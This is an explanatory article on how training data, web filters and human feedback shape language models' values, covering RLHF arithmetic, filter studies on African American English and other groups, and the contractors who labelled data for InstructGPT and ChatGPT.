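# Whose values shape AI systems through training data and human feedback

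## How human judgments enter a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. An assistant's moral views come from its training, not from rules that engineers write into its code. Developers gather text that other people wrote, pay people to write and judge sample answers, and draft documents on how the model should behave. Training uses this material to set the model's parameters, the billions of numbers from which it computes each reply.

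A model's values, as the term is used here, are the dispositions it shows in judging, advising and refusing. For example, if a woman asks whether she should leave her job to look after her father, who has dementia, one model might begin with her salary and pension, while another might ask why her brother isn't doing half of the caring. A model that answers in a similar way across thousands of such conversations has a disposition, whether or not anything inside it resembles a conviction. Developers often use the word "values" more ambitiously. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave, describes good values as genuine care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them. It also concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. This section uses the narrower sense because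 outsiders can test behaviour but cannot easily test motivation.

### Collecting text and pretraining on it

Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the longest. The program takes a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody labels sentences as wise or cruel at this stage. A way of talking about mothers or strikes becomes likely in the model's output because it was common in the training text.

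People therefore first influence a model through the choice of text it is trained on. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the training text for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, contains more than 10 trillion tokens. It came from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), websites copied by Anthropic's own crawler, licensed and privately obtained datasets, physical texts, the chats of users who allowed it, and the output of other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model reports that the company removed duplicates and filtered the material with classifiers, which are programs that sort documents into categories. The public summary does not give each source's share, so readers cannot work out how much weight any kind of writer has.

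*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a project led by the Allen Institute for AI that released its data as well as its models. The team drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion. They used "quality-aware upsampling", which repeats documents according to a measure of quality, so high-scoring pages can appear several times in the mix while low-scoring ones may be left out. Whoever defines quality in what looks like an engineering task decides whose prose the model imitates.

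The team then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and deliberately included examples of instructions and step-by-step reasoning. A model is called a "base model" after pretraining and before any training on human feedback. Such a model can reflect more than the web, as Olmo's does, because its makers had already included some examples of how an assistant behaves.

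### Example answers, preference data and the reward model

A base model continues text. It may follow a question with three more questions, because the web contains lists of questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Developers have since changed most details of the procedure, but its steps remain the clearest introduction to the subject.

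OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors as annotators, people who label data or judge a model's answers for training. For about 13,000 prompts (the texts a model responds to) in the training set, annotators wrote answers showing the behaviour OpenAI wanted. The model learned to predict these answers just as it had learned to predict web text. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning. It is the most direct channel for human judgments because the model is trained to predict the annotators' own sentences.

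Writing good answers is slow, and people find it easier to recognise an acceptable answer than to explain what makes it acceptable. So the annotators next ranked answers that the model had produced, between four and nine for each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each recording which answer the annotator judged better. OpenAI used these comparisons, called preference data, to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score.

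The last step was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. InstructGPT answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training adjusted InstructGPT's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No annotator read or labelled these answers. Training relied on the reward model's scores instead, so InstructGPT acquired any leaning the reward model had learned from the annotators' rankings.

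This small amount of human work had a large effect. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, and a separate group that had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. People also influenced the training less obviously, by writing the prompts. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, and annotators wrote the rest, so the annotators' preferences dealt largely with matters those customers had happened to raise. More than 96 percent of the dataset was in English.

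Many developers now train language models directly on preferences. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model without a separate reward model, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The annotators' choices matter just as much as they do when a reward model is used.

The order of the stages also varies among the open models compared in *Represented but misread* (2026). OLMo 2 went from example answers to direct preference training and then to reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before preference training. One version of Olmo 3 went straight from base model to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, supplies the score. In this kind of training, people choose the tasks and decide what counts as passing,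 but they don't compare answers.

### How a preference becomes a number

To get from "this annotator chose A" to a score, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula named after two statisticians. If rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(rA-rB)))

The probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. Training searches for the scores that make the choices in the preference data most probable. For a single pair of answers, if annotators choose A over B with frequency p, the best-fitting gap (A's score minus B's) is the natural logarithm of p/(1-p).

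Now take two groups of annotators who disagree. Group 1 prefers answer A 80 percent of the time, and group 2 prefers it only 20 percent of the time. If group 1 supplies 70 percent of the judgments and group 2 supplies 30 percent, the pooled rate for A is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The gap is then the logarithm of 0.62/0.38, or +0.49. Other mixes give other results:

| Share of group 1 | Share of group 2 | Pooled rate for A | Reward gap (rA-rB) |
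|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 62% | +0.49 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 60% | 44% | -0.24 |

Between the first row and the last, the developer changes only whom it recruits. The annotators' individual opinions, the question, the annotation instructions (the developer's written directions on how to judge) and the formula stay the same. As a result of the different recruitment, training with the reward model steers the assistant away from the answer it would otherwise have favoured.

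A reward model cannot distinguish one group's judgments from another's, because developers pool them without including who made each one as an input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. In their hypothetical case, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less often. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who needed to hear about the grant lose a great deal. Counting preferences is a crude measure because a mild preference counts as much as a desperate need.

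The formula also does not distinguish between two situations. A pooled rate of 62 percent could come from annotators who all find the choice close and each pick A about six times in ten, or from the two opposed camps described above. The usual reading assumes something like the first. As *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets out, it treats each choice as coming from an annotator drawn at random from a population, with annotators' individual biases all following a single statistical distribution. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats conflicting values as noise around a common truth. Where annotators really disagree, fitting the scores is a form of aggregation, a rule for combining differing judgments into one training signal, and the rule should be justified as a voting system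 would be. Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores, which removes the choices of the 38 percent who picked B from the data used for fitting.

A gap of 0.49 may look too small to worry about. How much it matters depends on the next stage, in which developers push the model towards high scores while penalising it for straying too far from its starting point. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of this trade-off. The odds of the trained model producing A over B equal the odds before this training, multiplied by exp(β(rA-rB)), where β expresses how hard the training pushes. Suppose the model at first produced the two answers equally often:

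- With β = 1, the 70/30 pool leads to a model that gives answer A 62 percent of the time, which matches the annotators.
- With β = 5, the same pool leads to a model that gives answer A 92 percent of the time.
- With β = 5 and the 40/60 pool, the figure is 23 percent.

A fairly divided group of annotators can therefore produce an assistant that gives the same answer almost every time, and a change in recruitment can move it most of the way toward the other answer. The people who wrote the model's earlier training text also influence the result, because that training determines how often the model gives each answer before the annotators' feedback is applied. If the model starts out giving answer A only once in a hundred times, the same strong push from the 70/30 pool raises this to only about one in ten.

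### Feedback from a model

Human annotators are slow and expensive, so developers have handed part of the judging to models. In this method, called AI feedback, a model judges answers in place of an annotator, usually guided by a document stating how a model should behave. Anthropic has trained Claude with a version of this method since 2023, at first under the name Constitutional AI. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude now uses the constitution to write sample conversations and responses, and to rank possible responses, for training later versions of Claude. A few people drafting a document can therefore influence far more comparisons than any group of annotators could make, so it matters who takes part in the drafting.

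Anthropic still uses human annotators, whom it calls crowd workers, through outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour from its models. The company's public summary for Claude Opus 5 mentions preference data among the training content but does not separate human judgments from those of models.

AI feedback still depends on the people who wrote the training text. A principle such as "avoid harm" needs interpretation, and Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a model gets its understanding of such words, and its intuitions about when they apply, from pretraining. That understanding reflects the whole collection of training text and the choices made in filtering and weighting it, rather than one annotator's life experience.

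### What an annotator's judgment is for

The arithmetic shows that recruitment matters, but whether 70/30 or 40/60 is the better mix depends on why an annotator's judgment should count. Coyne distinguishes three roles that judgment can have.

In the first role, extension, annotators apply the designers' view to cases the designers have no time to decide. For example, they may judge whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral. No fact settles that question, and a company may reasonably choose the manner of its own product. In this role, the developer should recruit people who are likely to choose as its designers would, and can test them on comparisons the designers have already judged. Disagreement with the designers counts as error, and the designers may overrule it freely.

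An annotator's judgment serves as evidence when it informs the developer about a fact. If an assistant has stated the dose of a medicine, the developer needs annotators who know about medicines, and two who contradict each other cannot both be right. Other facts are about what people think, such as whether a community finds the offensive words in a popular song unacceptable. For these, the annotators should be representative of the community and need no special expertise. Disagreement among them is the fact the developer wanted to learn, not a sign of error, so the training signal should record it as a percentage.

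Authority is the most demanding role. The annotator has the right to decide, and the developer has reason to comply even when it disagrees. Coyne's example is whether an assistant should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks the public should have binding input on how a widely used system handles a politically charged question. A lone contractor has no right to decide this. Coyne suggests that a group might acquire that right if the developer selects its members at random or so as to represent the population, and agrees in advance to be bound by their decisions. The group would then act as a sort of miniature legislature, and disagreement among its members would not be an error, just as a divided vote in parliament is not.

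How the two groups in the earlier example should be treated depends on which role the annotators have. If the designers favour answer A and want extension, they would consider group 2 wrong four times in five and dismiss it, and the gap would rise to +1.39. If the question concerns a medicine, the developer should find out which group understands medicines, and the groups' relative size is irrelevant. If the question is what a community believes, or what it has a right to decide, the pool has to match the community. If a 70/30 pool is used to represent a population that is actually 40/60, the model learns the opposite of what that population prefers.

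Developers rarely state which role they have in mind, so Coyne infers it from their methods. He classes InstructGPT as extension, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He classes Anthropic's early work on RLHF, from 2022, as evidence, because Anthropic let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and appealed to the wisdom of the crowd. His example of authority is jury learning, a 2022 method for classifying things such as abusive comments, in which the user specifies which groups decide the outcome and in what proportions. Jury learning fits that role awkwardly, because the user decides how much influence the jurors have.

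Coyne finds the roles of extension and authority incompatible, because authority requires annotators to be independent of the designers and extension works by removing that independence. If a developer drops annotators for disagreeing with its researchers, it has no grounds for presenting the remaining annotators' judgments as the public's.

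## Web text filters and the writers they remove

Developers collect pretraining text by copying pages from the web, then delete most of those pages with filters, programs that keep or drop a page according to fixed rules or a score. Filters select writers roughly as recruitment selects annotators, except that the writers never applied and cannot find out whether their pages were kept. Most of what researchers know about filtering comes from open corpora, text collections that anyone may download and inspect.

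### C4 and its list of banned words

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is an early open corpus whose filters researchers have studied closely. Colin Raffel and colleagues built it from one snapshot of Common Crawl, from April 2019, and developers trained the language models T5 and Switch Transformer on it. The filters had to delete whatever was not natural English. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, describe the main rules:

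- A page stays only if a program called langdetect puts the probability that it is English at 99 percent or more.
- A line goes if it has fewer than three words or does not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop.
- A page goes if it has fewer than five sentences, or if it contains "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use as placeholder text.
- A page goes if it contains even one word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

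Even the punctuation rule works against lyrics, poems and chat messages, which often lack full stops. But the word list has drawn most of the criticism. It was first used to stop a search engine from completing queries with rude words. It includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs, and a single match is enough to remove a page, whatever the page is about.

The snapshot held 1.1 billion English pages. The other rules left 395 million pages with 198 billion tokens, and the word list cut that to 365 million pages with 156 billion tokens. So the list removed about 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

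Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 pages that the list had removed. About 31 percent fell into groups of largely sexual material, while other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. Of the identity terms the team checked, words for sexual orientation had the strongest link with removal. The team also read 50 of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these discussed same-sex marriage.

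The best-known result concerns African American English, a variety with its own grammar that many Black Americans use. For example, "He be driving" means that he drives habitually. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a classifier that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had built from 60 million tweets and census data on race. The word list removed 42 percent of the pages labelled African American English and 32 percent of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, against 6.2 percent of those labelled white-aligned. In the finished corpus, 97.8 percent of pages were labelled white-aligned and 0.07 percent African American English.

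These figures depend on a classifier that makes many mistakes. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to read 1,054 C4 texts that the same classifier had assigned to the dialect. The readers found features of the dialect in 45 percent of the texts with the lowest confidence scores, but in only 23 percent of those with the highest. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. The 42 percent is therefore the removal rate for pages that the classifier assigns to African American English, including some that don't record anyone's speech.

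The list also explains less of the shortage than its reputation suggests. By Deas and colleagues' count, about 8 in every 10,000 pages in C4 are labelled African American English, compared with about 11 if the list had not been used. Most of the shortage must therefore come from the other rules or from the web snapshot itself. But the list did change which features of the dialect remained. Leaving out "is" ("he running") was the most common feature before the list was applied and much rarer afterwards. Deas and colleagues think this could affect Southern or working-class speakers more than others.

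The corpus is also uneven by country. Dodge and colleagues estimate that computers in the United States host 51 percent of its pages. For every 1,000 US-hosted pages, there are 34 in India, about one in the Philippines and fewer than one each in Nigeria and Pakistan, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Many people there publish through foreign hosts, so the gap in authorship is probably smaller.

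### Quality as likeness to a reference set

A word list can only delete pages, not rank them. To rank pages for GPT-3, OpenAI used a quality classifier, which scores a page by how closely it resembles text the developer already trusts. The developer gathers a reference set of such text and a random sample of the web. The classifier learns to tell the two apart by giving each word and short phrase a weight: positive if it is typical of the reference set, negative if it is typical of the random sample. For a new page, the classifier adds up the weights and converts the sum into a probability, using the same curve that turns a reward gap into a preference. Developers call this probability quality, though it estimates only how likely the page is to have come from the reference set, and nobody rates the page for accuracy or style.

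OpenAI's reference set consisted of books, Wikipedia and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined a public replica of the Reddit-linked part. The replica's largest sources were British and American news sites such as the BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post, and 1 percent of its sites supplied 75 percent of its pages. In 2016, 71 percent of Reddit's users were male.

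The team then rebuilt the classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers suit this comparison because the kind of writing is fairly similar across schools, while the areas differ in wealth and education. Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each difference is small on its own. The average score is one point higher where the share of adults with a degree is 17 percentage points higher, or where local home values, which the team used instead of income to measure wealth, are twice as high.

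The factors matter more when added together. Under the team's coefficients, a school in a wholly urban county where 60 percent of local adults have degrees would score about 12 points higher than one in a wholly rural county where 20 percent do, if the urban school also had four times as many pupils and nearby houses cost four times as much. Even so, the measured factors explain only 14 percent of the variation between schools. Public schools also scored 1.5 points higher than private ones with the other factors equal, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on money.

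Subject matter had much larger effects. Among opinion articles, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

The classifier's scores also matched few other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no difference between its scores for news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and those they rate as unreliable. Its scores for 12,100 essays from an English-language exam correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' marks, and the question a candidate answered predicted the classifier's score far better than those marks did. It ranked Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction.

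### Roles and places in AboutMe

School newspapers don't usually include information about their writers' jobs. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) instead used 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their creator. The team extracted the roles and places mentioned on those pages, then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Some filters checked quality and others checked whether a page was in English. For most filters, the team looked at which sites scored in the bottom and top tenths. If a filter treated a role no differently from the average, 10 percent of that role's sites would fall in each group.

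The classifier modelled on GPT-3's quality filter put 33 percent of home inspectors' sites in the bottom tenth and 38 percent of news correspondents' sites in the top tenth. All five quality filters that give a score favoured more prestigious occupations, but only weakly. Their scores were less consistently related to pay. To the team's surprise, every filter favoured individuals' pages over organisations' pages, many of which were short product listings.

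AboutMe reports that filters differed in how they scored parents' sites. A classifier that used Wikipedia as its reference set put 20 percent of the sites of people calling themselves "momma" in the bottom tenth, along with 19 percent for "mama" and "mommy" and 18 percent for "mummy". That is about twice the average rate, presumably because encyclopedia articles seldom use the language of such sites. By contrast, one language detector placed 29 percent of "mummy" sites in its top tenth, and another favoured both "mummy" and "mum" sites. A mother's blog could therefore be kept or removed depending on which filters a developer chose and how strictly it applied them.

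The paper lists the roles that each filter removed or kept most often. Homemakers and carers are not on those lists, and neither are the plain words "mother" and "father". The method covers only websites with a page about their creator, so it misses carers who have no site and provides little information about parenting forums, where thousands of people write at one address.

Several filters gave low scores to English pages from Asia. One language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a site from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and in others the detector misidentified English as another language because of the names of people, places or products. Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's scores and its economic output.

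### Filters for current open corpora

C4 and the GPT-3 classifier are now history, but *Data Caricatures* covers their successors, with 12 open corpora that include Dolma, FineWeb and DCLM, all published in 2024. Deas and colleagues counted the documents in each that the dialect classifier labelled African American English:

| Corpus | Share of documents | Roughly one document in |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.12% | 800 |
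| C4 without the word list | 0.11% | 900 |
| C4 | 0.07% | 1,300 |
| FineWeb | 0.03% | 3,600 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% | 9,000 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% | 113,000 |

The classifier's errors affect these figures too, so the order of the corpora is more reliable than the exact shares. For two other corpora, the paper's percentages don't match the counts beside them. The paper gives a share of 0.02 percent for Dolma's successor, the mix used for OLMo 2, but the counts imply about 0.13 percent. RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection, has the highest stated share, 0.18 percent, but its counts imply about twice that.

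The main change has been in how developers define quality. In 2020 it meant likeness to books, Wikipedia and popular links. Deas and colleagues report that in most recent work, including DCLM, developers judge a selection of text by how well a model trained on it does on benchmarks, which are standard tests based on material such as academic exams and video captions. Benchmark performance is a more defensible criterion than resemblance because developers can check whether the filter achieves its purpose. But exam questions and captions contain little African American English, so a developer who tunes a filter to them has no reason to keep any. FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb selected for educational value, has a share of the dialect about thirty times smaller than FineWeb's.

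Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters directly. Most were more likely to keep text in standard American English than text in African American English, particularly when the text came from social media or song lyrics. The study predates Olmo 3, whose makers repeat high-scoring pages. This repetition further shrinks the share of any dialect that a filter ranks low.

More text would not automatically mean better representation. Deas and colleagues estimate that over a quarter of the African American English in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to reproduce and may reinforce stereotypes. Some of that text came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The estimate is shaky because the three readers agreed little about what was appropriate and no better than chance about what was a stereotype. They agreed well on whether a native speaker had written a text, so that is the better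 test of whether a corpus represents the community.

### The penalty on African American English at each stage

Filtering happens before training. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) looks for disadvantages at later stages, using pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in standard American English and one in African American English.

Before a model reads a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A spelling such as "buildin'" may need three tokens where "building" needs one. Elle found that African American English needed slightly more tokens per word (0.07 on average) with every tokenizer tested, but Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer than the standard versions. To test whether the extra tokens cause the gap in accuracy between the dialects, Elle had nine models read everything letter by letter. The gap grew in five models and shrank in four, so most of it seems to come from what the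 models have learned.

For pretraining, Elle took nine finished base models and calculated how each text would change their parameters if training continued on it. Two texts that pushed the parameters in exactly the same direction would have a similarity of 1. Unrelated texts in standard English averaged 0.57, while the same problem written in standard English and African American English averaged only 0.35, about the same as a standard text and a copy with 15 percent of its characters deleted. The 0.57 may be partly due to shared phrasing, since the unrelated texts were also test problems and probably had a good deal of it in common. In a measurement that doesn't depend on that comparison, all nine models predicted African American English less well, giving the actual next token, on average, a little over half the probability they gave it in standard English.

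The evidence on reward models is inconsistent. Elle gave ten of them each problem in both standard English and African American English, with the same correct answer. They favoured standard English for problems about algorithms and African American English for logic and planning, but all the differences were small. Single words unique to African American English scored higher than words unique to standard English. The earlier study *Rejected Dialects* found a clearer bias. Reward models agreed with human preferences about 4 percent less often on African American English, frequently scored it lower, and steered conversations towards standard English even when the user wrote in the dialect. Elle's test used mathematics, logic, algorithms and planning problems with fixed answers, so it could miss a bias about how an assistant should talk.

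Users see the effects in finished models. In Elle's tests, accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points when a question was in African American English, more than after any of the random misspellings or translations. The gap appeared in every family of models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, 2025), which supplied the test questions, had already found this weakness in earlier GPT and Claude models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (Wu, Emami and colleagues, 2026) reports that six models prefer standard English and routinely "correct" the dialect.

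Elle's experiments support the claim that the penalty is measurable at every stage, but not the paper's stronger conclusion that it builds up at every stage. Elle trained no models, as the paper acknowledges, so it could not establish when the penalty arose or whether one stage caused the next. The study also didn't test web filters. A shortage of text in the dialect is a plausible reason models predict it badly, but nobody has yet shown how much of the gap a different filter would close.

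### What closed developers do not disclose

All this research relies on documented filters. Lucy and colleagues could rebuild only those that developers had described in enough detail, and they found some descriptions too vague to copy and others missing. Anthropic does not publish even what share of Claude's training text comes from each source. To repeat the AboutMe test on a commercial model, outsiders would need the unfiltered pages, the filters with their reference sets and cutoffs, and the order in which the developer applied the filters. Without these, they can test only the finished model. Elle, for example, could measure GPT-5.5's accuracy but could not examine its training or reward model.

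Developers may have good reasons to keep some of this private, since a filter helps make one model better than another, but that argument is weaker for audit results. A company could run its filters on the AboutMe sites and publish the removal rates by role and region without releasing any code.

### The case for filtering

Some filtering is unavoidable. Gururangan and colleagues, who criticize the practice, describe raw web text as full of repeated privacy policies, computer code, pornography and hate speech. A model trained on all of it would learn to produce the same material. Keeping every page that mentions a community or imitates its speech does not necessarily benefit that community, as the stereotyped texts in C4 show. Lucy and colleagues also note that removal can suit people who never agreed to have their work used for training.

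None of this justifies any particular filter. Gururangan and colleagues cite evidence that heavy use of the GPT-3 classifier made models worse at later tasks, so strict filtering can harm the models it is meant to improve. Dodge and colleagues advise against using word lists at all, because hateful text can avoid every listed word while a medical page uses several. Filters are easier to defend when companies state their aim and publish removal rates, so that outsiders can judge whether the aim was worth the loss.

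### Lost text and lost values

The studies show that the filter removed these people's pages, but not that the model lacks their values. Speakers of African American English disagree with one another about politics, religion and family as other people do, so their dialect does not correspond to a single moral outlook. Many also write in standard English, which filters tend to keep. A small share of a corpus does not necessarily have a small influence, either. The 0.07 percent of C4 is still about 280,000 documents, and nobody knows how many a model needs to learn how a community thinks about, for example, looking after the old.

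Dodge and colleagues come closest to linking training text with a model's attitudes. They asked a model built on T5 about 294,000 questions that made it choose between people from two ethnic groups, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to link "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones. C4 had a similar slant. Of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish", 73.2 percent were positive, compared with 65.7 percent of those near "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles, so a developer's choice of sources could plausibly shift a model's attitudes. The team says it has not shown that the text caused the model's bias.

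Showing that would take a controlled experiment. A developer would train one model with the "mama" pages and an otherwise identical model with those pages filtered out, then ask both whether a daughter should leave her job to care for her father. None of these studies included such an experiment. Even if the base models gave different advice, later training on human feedback could reduce or increase the difference.

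## The contractors behind InstructGPT and ChatGPT

A developer uses filters to choose web writers it never deals with, but it selects annotators through hiring tests, instructs them, pays them and decides whether to keep them. OpenAI relied on two groups of annotators before it released ChatGPT in November 2022. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner. Roughly three dozen employees of the outsourcing firm Sama, in Nairobi, read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help train a program to recognise such text.

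### Hiring annotators who agreed with the researchers

OpenAI found the InstructGPT annotators through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data labelling. As Ouyang and colleagues explain, candidates took a screening test with four parts:

- They flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as sexual, violent or political passages.
- They ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality.
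- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts that needed tact, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They stated for which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying offensive speech.

The researchers had flagged and ranked the same kinds of material themselves. They looked for candidates whose answers matched theirs about 75 percent of the time on both tasks and who averaged about 6 for their writing, though they made the final choice subjectively. The last question was a substitute for recruiting by background, because OpenAI wanted a team that could recognise offence against many groups but said it could not legally hire contractors based on demographic criteria.

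A 75 percent match is a demanding standard for questions of taste. In an earlier project on summarising text, researchers agreed with one another only 73 percent of the time. The tasks differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a researcher might well have struggled to match a colleague's answers 75 percent of the time.

OpenAI later sent the annotators a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Of those who gave a nationality, 22 percent were Filipino (about four people), 22 percent Bangladeshi (about four) and 17 percent American (about three). The numbers of men and women were fairly even. Three quarters were under 35 and nobody was 65 or over. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

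About half of the surveyed annotators described themselves as Southeast Asian. This group probably includes some Bangladeshis, since the published answers have no South Asian category. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, treats this figure as the share of annotators living in Southeast Asia, but the question was about ethnicity.

The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed workers from 30 countries, found that most data labellers are between 18 and 30 and poorly paid given their high level of education (AFP, 2025). The published InstructGPT survey does not cover the annotators' religion or politics, or whether they looked after children or relatives. Some may have known a lot about caring for a parent with dementia, but OpenAI did not select them for that knowledge.

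### What OpenAI told its annotators to reward

The annotation instructions for InstructGPT asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and OpenAI's researchers revised the instructions as the project went on. When collecting preference data for training, the researchers told annotators to put helpfulness first if these aims conflicted. For the final evaluations, they told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead, "since this is what we really care about".

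The evaluation instructions also had annotators settle borderline cases by choosing the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. That rule favours clear, polite and fairly short answers. It provides little guidance when a daughter asks whether to leave her job to care for her father. To rank two answers that differed on what she owes him, an annotator would have had to draw on personal views.

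At least one of InstructGPT's habits probably came from the instructions given to its annotators. When someone asked what would happen if you fired a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. They did not test this explanation, but a reward model trained on the annotators' judgments would pass on such a preference.

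### Agreement among annotators

The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. If the annotators had split in the same proportion on every pair of answers, that rate would mean about 84 percent preferred one answer and 16 percent the other. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so it could not tell from its data which of those comparisons were contested.

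A separate group of contractors, who produced no training data, came from the same vendors but did not take the screening test. They agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than the screened contractors did, so screening does not seem to have been necessary for this level of agreement.

OpenAI also split its training annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators in the four training groups 72.4 percent of the time and those of annotators in the fifth group 69.6 percent of the time. This small difference suggests that no individual's quirks had much influence.

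These tests provide weaker evidence about values. All the annotators came through the same two companies, and the main comparison was between InstructGPT and GPT-3, which often failed to answer the question. People with very different moral views could agree that an answer is better than no answer. Researchers only later tested directly whether annotators from other backgrounds would produce a different model.

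Ouyang and colleagues name three groups whose preferences they aligned the model to: the annotators, the researchers themselves, and the customers who wrote the prompts. The researchers wrote the annotators' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They admit that the customers did not represent all users. For most of the project, OpenAI chose customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which favoured people in those employees' networks. The team does not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

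### Labelling toxic text in Nairobi

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages describing things like child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. Sama divided the annotators into teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), an investigation for TIME magazine, draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the annotators.

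OpenAI used labels from annotators in Nairobi to train a program that detects toxic text, which it eventually built into ChatGPT. It also confirmed that the work had helped remove toxic material from training data. The annotators thus influenced what ChatGPT would not output and, through a web filter, what text later models were trained on.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. According to TIME, the most junior annotators, who made up most of the teams, earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and those who checked their work could earn up to $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 at the time. Sama gave a higher range of $1.46 to $3.74, and said that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and team leaders.

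All four annotators told Perrigo that the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic description of sexual abuse. They said counselling was rare and unhelpful because of pressure to keep working, and two said they could attend only group sessions. Sama denied this, saying licensed therapists had been available for individual sessions at any time. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could get individual counselling and refuse any material without penalty.

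Sama stopped the work in early 2022, eight months before the contracts were due to end. It said OpenAI had asked it, in a separate project, to collect images, some of them in illegal categories. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication, saying that it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse and had not opened the files. Four Sama employees said managers gave them another reason, an earlier TIME article about the company's moderators for Facebook.

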